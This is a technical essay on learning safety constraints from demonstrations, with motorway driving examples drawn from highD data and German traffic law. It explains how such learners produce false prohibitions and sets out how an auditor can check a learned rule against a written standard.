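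1. Train an agent to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost very low. The cost of a trip is 1 minus the product of its $\zeta$ values.
2. Record trips by this agent.
3. Adjust the network to raise $\zeta$ on the demonstrators' trips and lower it on the agent's.

The adjustment in step 3 follows this gradient, the direction in which the likelihood of the demonstrations rises fastest:

$$\underset{\text{demonstrations}}{\text{average}}\ \nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\ \ -\ \underset{\text{agent trips}}{\text{average}}\ \nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

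Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights, and $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the $\zeta$ values along a trip $\tau$. The two averages cancel where the agent behaves like the demonstrators, but only the second counts where it does something they never did, so $\zeta$ falls there. A further term pushes $\zeta$ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids as little as possible while still explaining the demonstrations.

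Learning a constraint from demonstrations can produce false prohibitions in two ways. The agent's trips are the only examples of what to forbid, and they include harmless behaviour that the demonstrators happened not to show. The network also gives a value for situations it has no examples of, because neither the agent nor the demonstrators reached them.

Anwar and colleagues ran a test that shows how such errors can stay hidden. They compared their method with an adapted imitation-learning method on a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to move more than 3 units backwards, and both methods matched the expert. They then applied the learned constraints to a simple robot that had to move in a circle and to the four-legged robot with two legs disabled.

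These agents again reached the expert's level under the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' own method. Under the constraint from the imitation method, they never broke the true rule but earned less than agents trained without any constraint. The researchers concluded that this constraint forbade too much. The extra prohibitions had done no harm on the original task, because the robot could do what the expert did without violating them.

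Their own constraint transferred well, but the true rule was a single straight boundary. Gaurav and colleagues later tried the method on four small problems. It found the right constraint in one problem and a roughly right constraint in another. They note that the method may have needed more careful tuning for each problem.

### Several tasks, one constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe constraint learning as a game between two players, both of them programs. The policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for a constraint under which this policy costs as much as possible compared with the expert's:

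$$\max_{c}\ J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$$

$J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under constraint $c$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The method takes the reward, the expert's trips and a class of possible constraints, such as all straight boundaries or all networks of a certain size, and returns the best constraint it finds over many rounds. For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that an agent trained under this constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and, after enough rounds, is almost as safe.

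But a constraint can meet this guarantee and still forbid far too much. Reinforcement learning commonly rewards an agent for acting somewhat randomly, so the agent occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player then does best by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. Kim and colleagues warn that such a constraint forbids "all untaken rather than just unsafe behavior" and would probably work badly on a new task.

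Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share one constraint. In the two-lane example, this could mean adding recordings of drivers who have to use the right lane to leave at the next exit. These recordings would show that using the right lane is allowed.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze with ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. The robot could walk through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. A network trained on one task learned nonexistent walls, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining their outputs did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls. This suggests that the demonstrations have to be pooled before training, because a network trained on only one task turns the gaps in its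 data into walls.

Recovering the constraint exactly would take far more data. Kim and colleagues show that this can be done with as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. Each expert must be optimal and held back by the constraint, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Scobee and Sastry's small grid has 81 squares and 8 moves, so it would need 648 such experts.

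Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery of the constraint the wrong goal for realistic problems. They prove the weaker result that, if the recorded tasks are a large enough random sample, the agent will do nearly as well as the experts on new tasks of the same kind, in both reward and safety. This limits the average harm from false prohibitions, but a constraint could still block a rare task, such as pulling over for an ambulance, because rare tasks have little effect on the average.

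Adding more tasks does not help if every task's reward leaves out the same thing. Suppose drivers avoid a potholed strip of road to protect their tyres, and no task's reward accounts for tyre damage. Demonstrations from ten tasks then lead to the same false prohibition on driving over the strip as demonstrations from one.

### Allowing only mixtures of what people did

The method of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, does not use the demonstrators' rewards at all. It comes from the work on convex sets that Baert and colleagues tried to apply to their tree. The inputs are safe demonstrations from several policies and a list of features. The program works as follows:

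1. For each demonstrated policy, calculate the average total of every feature over a trip, with later steps counting less. This gives one point per policy.
2. Enclose all the points in their *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains them.
3. Train an agent on any new reward, on condition that its own averages stay inside the hull.

The set of permitted policies is

$$S=\Big\{\pi:\ f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i f(\pi_i),\ \ w_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1\Big\}$$

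where $f(\pi)$ is the list of feature averages for a policy, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$ are the demonstrated policies and the $w_i$ are the weights of the mixture. If the true cost is a weighted sum of the features, the cost of a mixture lies between the costs of the policies in it. When all of those are within the budget, the mixture is too.

This guarantee holds only if the demonstrations are safe, the averages are accurate and the cost is a weighted sum of the listed features. The demonstrators need not have chosen well. If the danger depends on rain and rain is not a feature, the guarantee does not apply.

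The hull turns missing behaviour into a prohibition more directly than the other methods do. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set of policies that the demonstrations can guarantee safe. For any policy outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. The program therefore rejects the policy because it might be unsafe, even without evidence that it is.

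Suppose the only feature is the share of each trip spent in the right lane. Ten drivers who always stay on the left all have a share of 0, so the hull is a single point and the agent may never use the right lane. If one of the ten stays in the right lane instead, the rule depends on how the designers group the recordings. Counting each driver as a separate policy gives a hull from 0 to 1, which allows any share. But if the designers treat all ten drivers as samples of one policy, the hull is a single point at 0.1, and the agent has to use the right lane for exactly a tenth of its driving.

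The hull grows as the demonstrations become more varied. Lindner and colleagues prove that it eventually contains the best safe policy for the kinds of reward the demonstrators had, provided the demonstrators were at least approximately optimal. This can take a lot of data because the true safe set may have many corners. With ten features, as in the motorway rule, the number of corners can grow with the fifth power of the number of constraints.

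At a simulated road junction, cars needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With fewer, the program sometimes found no policy inside the hull, so the car fell back on standing still before the junction, which is safe but prevents it from crossing.

Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixtures of earlier behaviour cannot really generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The junction test is partial evidence against this. Lindner and colleagues learned a constraint only from cars turning left or right, and a car following that constraint could still drive straight on safely and earn a good reward. The objection still applies to tasks that need feature averages outside the demonstrated range, such as driving more slowly than any demonstrator did.

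### Allowing occasional violations

The soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues needs the reward and the demonstrations. It alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and raising the cost of the policies found so far while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within a fixed budget.

This method can allow for the one driver in ten who uses the right lane. If each right-lane trip has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1 per trip on average, the ten drivers meet the constraint exactly. An agent that would otherwise have used the right lane for half its trips can use it for at most one in ten. The constraint no longer forbids the right lane, but it still imposes an unintended preference for the left.

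In its theoretical form, the procedure continues until the constraint rules out every policy but the expert's and the agent produces the same trips as the expert. Any habit of the expert's that the reward does not explain then ends up in the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that if demonstrators choose badly, the method would find a different constraint under which their behaviour was optimal. If a driver dawdled, for example, the method would infer a rule against hurrying.

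### Why the demonstrations do not settle the constraint

Even with a correct reward and perfect demonstrators, many constraints explain the same recordings. A set of prohibitions is *consistent* if the demonstrators obeyed it and no permitted trip would have earned them more. Adding a prohibition on something they never did keeps the set consistent, because they still obeyed it and it leaves them fewer alternatives. If the original set permits $m$ combinations of state and action that the demonstrators never used, prohibiting any subset of these gives $2^m$ consistent sets. Twenty unused combinations give more than a million, and more recordings of the same behaviour don't reduce this number.

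Scobee and Sastry's threshold and the extra term of Anwar and colleagues roughly favour the smallest consistent set, but there may be several smallest sets. In the formulation of Chou and colleagues, every better route that a demonstrator passed up must contain at least one forbidden square, which could be any of its unvisited squares. If a shortcut crosses five unvisited squares, there are 31 ways to forbid at least one of them, and five of these forbid just one square.

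The smallest set of prohibitions that explains the missing behaviour can also be wrong. Suppose two shortcuts cross at one square, and each is blocked at a different place away from the crossing. Forbidding only the crossing would explain why nobody took either shortcut, but that prohibition is false, and it misses both real ones.

A definite conclusion is possible for some squares. If safe demonstrations have visited every square of a shortcut except one, the remaining square must be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to find part of the constraint that is guaranteed to be correct if their assumptions about the demonstrators and the reward hold.

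If the reward is incomplete, the intended constraint may be inconsistent with the demonstrations. Suppose again that trucks keep drivers out of the right lane, no rule forbids the lane, and the reward ignores trucks and rates the right lane slightly higher. Without a prohibition, the drivers appear to have made a mistake by avoiding the lane, so the correct answer, that the lane is allowed, is not among the consistent sets and a preference for small sets cannot select it.

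Most methods take the reward as given because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. Any error in that reward then ends up in the learned constraint. Other methods learn the preferences of several demonstrators along with the constraint.

### Inventing the missing behaviour

Many learners find out what to forbid by letting an agent try things in a simulator or by studying recordings of bad behaviour. The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues needs neither. It starts from safe demonstrations and a known reward, and it invents the bad behaviour itself:

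1. Learn from the demonstrations how actions change the state.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, 24 steps long in their experiments, and create 64 variations by adding random changes to the actions.
3. Use the learned model to predict where each variation leads.
4. Compare its reward, including an estimate of what comes afterwards, with the reward for the expert's own actions.
5. Keep the variations that score higher, and train a network to mark them as forbidden.

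Zhang and colleagues call these variations *counterfactuals*. The network also trains on the demonstrations, which it has to mark as allowed, and it has to place the boundary so that the expert's actions look like the best ones permitted.

Zhang and colleagues justify this method with the strictest form of the shared inference. They prove that if the expert's behaviour is the best possible under the given reward and the predictions are exact, any variation with a higher score must break the constraint at some point. They don't expect these conditions to hold perfectly in practice, so they checked the variations on five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the variations that the program kept contained a real violation. However, the experts in these tasks pursued the same reward that the program used.

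A network trained only on the invented examples forbade every step in a large set of test recordings, on all five tasks. Training on the demonstrations as well made the constraint much more accurate, but on each task it still allowed fewer steps than the true constraint did. For a hopping robot, it allowed 24% of steps, while the true constraint allowed 45%.

An incomplete reward undermines the proof, because the expert's behaviour is no longer the best possible under that reward. Suppose the program's reward gives 10 points for the right lane and 9 for the left, but trucks make the right lane worth only 7, so the expert stays on the left. Every variation that moves safely into the right lane scores higher than the expert, so the program keeps it as an example of forbidden behaviour. With the complete reward, the same variation would score lower and the program would drop it. By generating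 more variations, the program can produce any number of examples that support the false prohibition.

Zhang and colleagues tested an inaccurate reward, though not one with a missing part, by replacing the true reward with a network trained to imitate it. On one of the four-legged robot tasks, violations per 1,000 steps rose from 15 to 89. When they also trained the network to match how the true reward changes with small changes in state and action, there were still 67. Here the errors in the reward led to missed prohibitions. However, both networks learned from the complete reward, which the designers of a motorway car would not have.

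## What human demonstrations carry besides the intended rule

Anything that influences how people drive but is missing from the reward can end up in the learned constraint, including surrounding traffic, local custom, taste, skill and error. These causes distort the constraint in different ways, so an auditor can often guess the cause from its shape.

### Slow trucks and fine weather

Trucks in Germany are generally limited to 80 km/h and mostly keep to the right lane, according to *Statistical Analysis of High-Flow Traffic States* (2013). *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic* bases its calculations for a three-lane motorway on an average vehicle length of 8.3 m in the right lane, 4.57 m in the middle and 4.25 m in the left. If trucks average 14 m and cars 4.25 m, about two in five vehicles in the right lane are trucks.

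The highD recordings show the same pattern. *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway* (Li, Yang and Pan, 2021) examined lane changes at one three-lane site. Of 433 lane changes by trucks, 403 were between the right and middle lanes, compared with 764 of 2,905 by cars. Lane changes measure lane use only indirectly, but trucks clearly made little use of the left lane.

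In dense traffic, car drivers stay on the left to avoid getting trapped behind a slow vehicle, according to *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic*. Close to a motorway's capacity, the left lane becomes denser than the right, although drivers are legally required to keep right whenever possible. In *Highway traffic data*, Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019) found that the middle lane was the busiest in most of highD's three-lane recordings, and that the left lane's share grew as traffic increased.

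Cars in the recordings keep out of the right lane because of slow trucks, not because the lane is prohibited. None of the ten features in the motorway rule measures whether a neighbouring vehicle is a truck or how fast it is going, so the tree could not link the avoidance to slow trucks. Counting the trucks as demonstrators fills the right lane with examples, many of them at around 80 km/h. If the designers keep only the cars, the lane has fewer examples, and a density-based learner is more likely to forbid it.

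Trucks are also more common in highD than on nearby roads. They make up about 23% of its vehicles, but Kruber and colleagues found a share of only 13.3% in the 2017 figures from a traffic counter near one of the sites. The time of day explains part of the difference, because most recordings were made between 8:30 am and 1 pm, when trucks are more common than in the afternoon rush hour. Kruber and colleagues could not explain the rest, and they warn anyone who models traffic from highD to allow for the high share of trucks.

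Other circumstances narrow the data further:

- **Site.** One of the six sites supplied 37 of the 60 recordings, as Wang and Gao (2025), in *Lane Change Inconsistencies in the highD Dataset*, point out. A rule learned from all of highD is therefore largely a rule about one stretch of road.
- **Season.** Krajewski and colleagues write that most recordings took place in winter, which is why there are hardly any motorcycles. Kruber and colleagues give the month as September. Either way, a learner gets almost no examples of how to drive near a motorcycle.
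- **Traffic.** Only 2.3% of vehicles averaged 60 km/h or less, and only 0.9% braked hard enough for Kruber and colleagues to call it active braking. At the other extreme, just 1,521 of about 110,000 vehicles never had another vehicle in view ahead of them. The data contain few jams and few empty roads.
- **Emergencies.** No vehicle drove on the hard shoulder where highD numbers it as a lane. A ban on using it would be right for ordinary driving and wrong for a car with a burst tyre.

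A learned prohibition that reflects the circumstances of the demonstrations usually changes when those circumstances change. If the same method learns to forbid the right lane from demonstrations on busy mornings but not from those on quiet ones, the drivers more likely avoided the lane because of traffic than because of a rule.

### Custom against law

Drivers also break rules together, and a learner that treats them as experts will learn the custom instead of the law. At the site that Li and colleagues studied, the limit was 120 km/h, but 419 of 2,900 lane-changing cars, or 14%, were doing at least 126 km/h. (Cars that change lanes are often overtaking, so the share among all cars was probably lower.)

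The motorway rule forbids speeds above 171 km/h. That ceiling looks reasonable for the four highD sites without a speed limit, but it is 51 km/h over the limit at the 120 km/h site, where 37 of the 60 recordings were made. The speed limit was not among the features, so the tree could not have learned a different ceiling for each site.

Stop signs are a more extreme case. In August 2023, Tesla CEO Elon Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which learned from videos of human driving. At one intersection the car slowed but rolled past the stop line. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

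The 0.5% figure is hard to interpret. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first says 5% before his colleague corrects him, and the figure counts only drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs, a much stricter test than stopping at one. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations*, a camera study by a campaign group, found that 44.5% of vehicles did not stop properly. Incomplete stops are clearly common, but the rate depends on the definition and the place.

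Neither account of the drive describes how Tesla trained the car to stop, but choosing suitable footage would fit the company's general practice. A biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes workers who graded video clips so that the network learned only from people who "handled a situation well". Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

Such grading can also add a bias. Some Tesla workers were told that the system should ignore signs against U-turns and right turns on red so that it would drive more like a human, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*, which summarises Business Insider interviews.

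Tesla's network imitates drivers and does not infer a constraint, but a constraint learner trained on the same footage would make errors that depend on its method. Some methods infer a constraint when demonstrators pass up a reward. Drivers who roll through stop signs take the reward of saved time, so such a method would miss the prohibition on rolling through. A one-class tree could make a worse error and forbid complete stops, because they are outliers if only one stop in 200 is complete.

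When a learned limit lies slightly beyond the legal one, an auditor can suspect that it reflects drivers' customs, but the manufacturer may also have designed the car to break the law. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes a rolling stop that Tesla had built in as an option. The car could roll through an all-way stop if it was traveling below 5.6 mph, no relevant traffic or pedestrians were near, and a few other conditions held. Speeding could also come from either source. Five former Tesla workers told Reuters (2026) that clips of the system regularly showed it speeding. One of them said it exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla added an aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Adding such a mode is a product decision, regardless of what the network had learned from its training videos.

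### Differences of taste

Drivers who obey every rule still differ in how fast they like to go and how much room they leave. Such a preference harms a learned constraint when all the drivers share it, because an option they all avoid looks forbidden. If some drivers choose that option, their trips show that it is allowed, at least to a learner that rejects any prohibition a demonstrator has broken.

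A density-based learner can also wrongly forbid behavior that falls between two common habits. Suppose half the drivers follow one second behind the vehicle ahead and the other half follow three seconds behind. The density curve for the gap has two peaks, so the one-class tree may draw a separate box around each and exclude the values between them. A car that follows at two seconds then breaks the learned rule, even though it keeps a larger gap than half the demonstrators.

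Mixing vehicle types could have the same effect. In *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars* (2021), which uses highD, cars followed the vehicle ahead by 1.53 seconds on average, and trucks by 2.76 seconds. The two groups overlap, so their combined curve may well have a single peak. The overlap is smaller at very short gaps. Kruber and colleagues found that trucks make up 23% of all vehicles but 7.9% of those that came within half a second of the vehicle ahead.

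Few real driving rules allow a small or large amount of something but forbid a medium amount, so a forbidden strip between two permitted regions is suspicious.

### Skill, body and controls

People also avoid what they find difficult. A learner driver who never overtakes gives the same evidence as an experienced driver on a road where overtaking is illegal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning the task while a program is used to infer what they want. The order of such people's recordings is informative, because a manoeuvre that is missing from someone's first ten trips and common in the next ten was probably too hard at first.

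Demonstrations also reflect the physical limits of the demonstrator's body or vehicle, such as the 4 m/s² maximum acceleration of the engine in Scobee and Sastry's paper. That limit stays in the learned rule even if the new agent has a stronger engine and no longer needs it.

Behaviour recorded in a simulator depends on the controls as well as the person using them. AMRL, a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, published rules for when to speed up, slow down or change lanes, which a program had learned from a person steering a simulated car with a joystick. The laboratory calls the person's driving "significantly less predictable" than the behaviour in its other demonstrations. One rule for returning to the right after moving left depends partly on whether the car is still short of a point about 236 m along the road.

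No driver would give that as a reason for changing lanes. It could be a quirk of the joystick driving, or of a few recordings that happened to have similar traffic on that stretch. Either way, a reader can spot the fault because the rule uses a quantity that shouldn't matter.

The laboratory's model of the car's controls cancels any acceleration above 25 m/s and any braking below 20 m/s. If people recorded demonstrations under such controls, their speeds would stay close to a band from 72 to 90 km/h, whatever they wanted to do. A constraint learner that did not account for the controls could learn the edges of the band as a speed limit and a minimum speed. An auditor should therefore compare each learned limit with the settings of the recording equipment, since a close match suggests that the limit came from the equipment.

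### Acting to teach

People may act differently when they know a pupil is watching than when they just want to get the job done. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) studied this by asking people to move through small grids of coloured tiles, some safe and some penalised, either to do well or to show another person which colours were safe. The teachers chose routes that revealed more about the tiles, even where these were less efficient. Standard programs for inferring rewards learned more from the teachers than from the people who were just doing the task.

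A constraint learner may not benefit in the same way, because it takes the reward as given and assumes that people favor efficient routes. Suppose the direct route to a goal takes four steps and a detour over an orange tile takes six, with a penalty of 1 per step. The teacher always takes the detour to show that orange is safe. Scobee and Sastry's model predicts that 88% of people would take the direct route, so forbidding that route would bring a gain of 2.1, far above their threshold of 0.1. The learner would therefore forbid the direct route by mistake, although it would correctly learn that the orange tile is allowed.

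The drivers in highD could hardly see the drone, so they were not teaching anyone. Demonstrators are more likely to be teaching in robotics, where they usually know that a machine will learn from what they do. Long detours that don't benefit the demonstrator are one sign of this. The demonstrators' instructions are better evidence, if anyone kept them.

### Systematic mistakes

Researchers call a demonstrator *Boltzmann-rational* if their choices, including random slips, follow Scobee and Sastry's exponential formula. Robotics papers still commonly model demonstrators this way, including *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). But some mistakes are not random. If drivers consistently overestimate the danger of a lane where other cars merge, nearly all of them will avoid it, and the recordings will look as if a rule had kept them out.

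Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Their argument treats behaviour as the product of two unknowns:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that an observer sees, $R$ is the reward the person wants and $p$ is the *planner*, the way in which the person turns wants into actions. Suppose a driver always stays in the left lane. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this perfectly:

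1. The driver prefers the left lane and chooses well.
2. The driver prefers the right lane and always chooses the worst option.
3. The driver has no preference and stays on the left out of habit.

More recordings of the same driver cannot show which of the three pairs is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation fails too, because absurd pairs such as the second and third can be about as simple to describe as any that fit the behaviour.

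Constraint-learning methods avoid part of this problem by assuming the reward is known. But a similar ambiguity remains, because a driver who avoids the lane to obey a rule can look the same as one who avoids it by mistake.

The usual reply is that a learner need not rely on behaviour alone. Even the weak assumption that people do not usually choose the worst option rules out the second explanation. A learner can also try to find out what errors people make. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cites several studies from 2016 to 2022 in which modelling these errors can improve what a program infers about people's goals.

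Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tested a general version of this idea, in which a neural network learned the planner from data. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning people's errors gained. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases and found that treating them as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference at all. However, a program could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, but only if it had the correct model of the bias. An impatient person's detours, for instance, can reveal how strong a temptation is.

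Skalse and Abate (2022) examined what happens when a learning algorithm assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), they found that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward. Given unlimited data, an algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still identifies the best policies if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Random slips meet that condition, but a mistake that most people make most of the time does not.

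How much harm a slightly wrong model does is less clear. *Supervised Reward Inference* also describes a 2023 result: when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion for one particular error, a wrong guess about how random people are. If the demonstrator's consistency is $\eta^{E}$ and the learner assumes $\eta$, the demonstrator behaves exactly like someone of the assumed consistency whose reward is multiplied by $\eta^{E}/\eta$. The resulting loss is at most proportional to

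$$\left(\frac{\eta^{E}}{\eta}-1\right)^2$$

so the limit for a 10% error is a hundredth of the limit for a 100% error. The 2023 result describes what can happen with the worst kind of error, so the two don't conflict.

The milder result does not carry over to constraint learning. A program that learns a reward can compensate for a wrong guess about drivers' consistency by rescaling the reward, but one that takes the reward as given can adjust only the constraint. Suppose the right lane is worth 1 unit less than the left, and drivers are three times as consistent as the program assumes. About 5% of them use the right lane, so ten recordings will probably contain none, while the program's assumption predicts 27%. Forbidding the lane then brings a gain of 0.31, which passes Scobee and Sastry's threshold even though the drivers made no mistake and the reward was right. With the correct consistency,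 the gain would have been 0.05.

Systematic mistakes are the hardest bias to recognise because the recordings may show no sign of them. The best test is to correct the mistake and observe the demonstrators again. Drivers who avoided a merging lane only because they wrongly thought it was unsafe may start using it once they learn that it is safe, but drivers who were obeying a rule have no new reason to use it.

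### Demonstrators who break the rule

Some demonstrators simply do what the intended constraint forbids. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, tested how much of this their method could take. The method is different from the tree behind the motorway rule:

1. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the states that the demonstrators visited. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly.
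2. A second program learns the best way to reach the goal with no constraint at all.
3. States that this unconstrained agent visits and the first network reconstructs badly become examples of what to forbid.
4. Another network turns the examples into a formula.

In the test, simulated agents had to cross a map from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding a forbidden area. The researchers then replaced some of these agents with ones that ignored the constraint and took the most direct route. The overlap in the table is the score from Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, where 1 is a perfect match. On the map, $x$ measures distance across and $y$ measures distance up.

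| Trips by rule-breakers | Learned forbidden area | Overlap with the true area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $x<10.9$ and $y>7.6$ | 0.86 |
| 10% | $x<11$ and $y>6.2$ | 0.81 |
| 20% | $x<10$ and $y>4.4$ | 0.67 |
| 30% | $x<10$ and $y>13.8$ | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method can learn appropriate constraints even when up to 20% of the trips break the rule. That conclusion is generous, because at 20% the lower edge of the learned forbidden area moves from 7.6 to 4.4. If the learned area still covers all of the true one, as the formulas suggest it nearly does, an overlap of 0.67 means that a third of the area the learned rule forbids is actually allowed.

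The forbidden area in the learned rule also grew with up to 20% rule-breakers, then shrank abruptly at 30%. The growth is surprising because rule-breakers show the forbidden area in use, which would be expected to make the rule more lenient. If the area remaining at 30% lies entirely inside the true one, the rule misses 60% of the true area. A designer who saw only the rule at 20% would worry about false prohibitions, but with slightly worse data the same method would have produced mostly missed ones. Baert and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and they show only one map and one formula for each level, so part of the pattern could be chance.

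Human violations also differ from those in the test, where every rule-breaker took the same direct route and everybody else obeyed completely. On a road, many people break a rule slightly. The share of lane-changing cars above 126 km/h, 14%, is already in the range where the overlap was dropping, and even the lower estimate of incomplete stops, 44.5%, is far above any violation rate in the experiment.

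### What more recordings would cure

More data of the same kind removes errors that come from chance. Suppose 2% of drivers use the right lane on a clear road. The probability that none of $n$ recorded drivers does so is $0.98^n$, which is 36% for 50 drivers and less than 2% for 200. With enough drivers, a learner that rejects any prohibition a demonstrator has broken will probably drop a false prohibition on the right lane. Differences of taste help, because a larger group includes more drivers who like the unusual option. One person's clumsiness with a joystick also matters less when other people contribute demonstrations.

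Collecting more recordings doesn't help if they all exclude the same situation. A drone that films only in daylight will record no night driving, whether it films for 16 hours or 16,000. More recordings also won't show a speed that the simulator's controls don't allow, or correct a mistake that everyone makes. A larger sample makes the bias look better supported, because thousands of drivers appear to agree on the rule.

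A density-based learner may still forbid rare behaviour even when it appears in the demonstrations. Adding more drivers leaves the 2% at 2%, so their part of the density curve stays low. Likewise, if one stop in 200 at stop signs is complete, a million clips contain 5,000 complete stops and 995,000 incomplete ones. Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo* reports that the Tesla also tried to run a red light on the same 2023 drive. More video of ordinary drivers could plausibly help with that, because nearly all of them wait at red lights, but it would have taught the car to roll through stop signs more smoothly.

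More data can even make a learner discard a correct rule, if it drops every prohibition that has a single exception. If 1% of drivers break a real prohibition, a sample of 50 drivers has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

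## Writing down the intended behaviour first

Baert and colleagues called the last motorway clause "debatable", and nobody can settle the debate without a written standard. Without one, a defence can sound plausible only because someone invented it after reading the clause. One such defence is that a car outside the right lane leaves room for vehicles joining the motorway. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) does derive a similar duty from German law, under which a car must not move into the rightmost lane while a vehicle ahead is about to enter from a ramp. But the highD scenarios checked in that paper had no access ramps, and none of the ten features in the motorway rule measures whether a ramp is present.

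A ban on the *left* lane in the same traffic would be at least as easy to defend. People can find a reason for almost any rule they read, so auditors should write the reference standard before anyone opens the learned rule. Ideally, they also date the finished document so that later changes are visible.

### What goes into the standard

A useful standard has six parts:

- required behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance
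- forbidden behaviour, such as reversing on a motorway
- optional behaviour, where the car may do either of two things
- features that must not matter by themselves, such as how far along the filmed stretch the car is
- priorities, for cases where the car cannot obey every rule at once
- exceptions

Designers could easily leave out optional behaviour, because a list of prohibitions covers only what is forbidden. But if a learned constraint forbids one of two permitted options, the other becomes mandatory, and auditors will notice this only if the standard lists both options.

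The description of which features must not matter needs careful wording. For example, the distance to the vehicle behind is relevant when a car changes lanes, so the standard cannot exclude it altogether. It can instead require that this distance alone never make a lane forbidden.

Priorities matter because rules conflict. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes *rulebooks*, which rank rules by importance, as a common solution. Under a rulebook, a car may cross a line to avoid an obstacle, because avoiding a collision ranks higher. The motorway rule has no such ranking, since breaking any clause carries a penalty of 1.

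Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, give a procedure for turning legal text into entries of this kind:

1. Split the rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). If the law gives no premise, write "always".
2. Find every exception and add its opposite to the premise.
3. Break vague words down into conditions that a program can check.

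### Which lane German law allows

Germany's road traffic regulations are the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), published by the federal justice ministry and last amended in January 2026. Section 2(2) requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible. The German parliament's petitions committee (Petitionsausschuss des Bundestages) confirms that this applies on motorways. After overtaking, drivers must return to the right as soon as possible (section 5(4)).

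As an exception, Section 7(1) lets drivers leave the right lane when traffic is dense enough to justify it. Section 7(3c) makes another exception for roads outside towns where dashed lines mark three lanes in one direction. Drivers may stay in the middle lane as long as a vehicle is standing or driving to the right of it, even if only now and then. With more than three lanes, the same applies to the second lane from the right. This exception does not cover the left lane.

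For a car on a motorway, this gives the following verdicts:

| Road and traffic | Right lane | Middle lane | Left lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, little traffic | Required | (none) | Only to overtake |
| Three lanes, nobody to the right | Required | Only to overtake | Only to overtake |
| Three lanes, vehicles to the right now and then | Allowed | Allowed | Only to overtake |
| Dense traffic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

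The scenarios of Baert and colleagues had two or three lanes in each direction, and whether their last clause leads to unlawful driving depends on the road. The clause applies only when there is little traffic nearby, so the exception for dense traffic is irrelevant. On a road with two lanes in each direction, the clause pushes the car into the left lane, which is unlawful unless the car is overtaking. On a road with three lanes in each direction and a truck in the right lane every few hundred metres, it pushes the car into the middle lane, where the car may lawfully stay.

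The clause is a false prohibition on both roads, because the law allows the right lane in every row of the table. Only the lawfulness of the resulting preference differs between the roads. An audit should therefore record separate verdicts on what the rule forbids and what the car does as a result.

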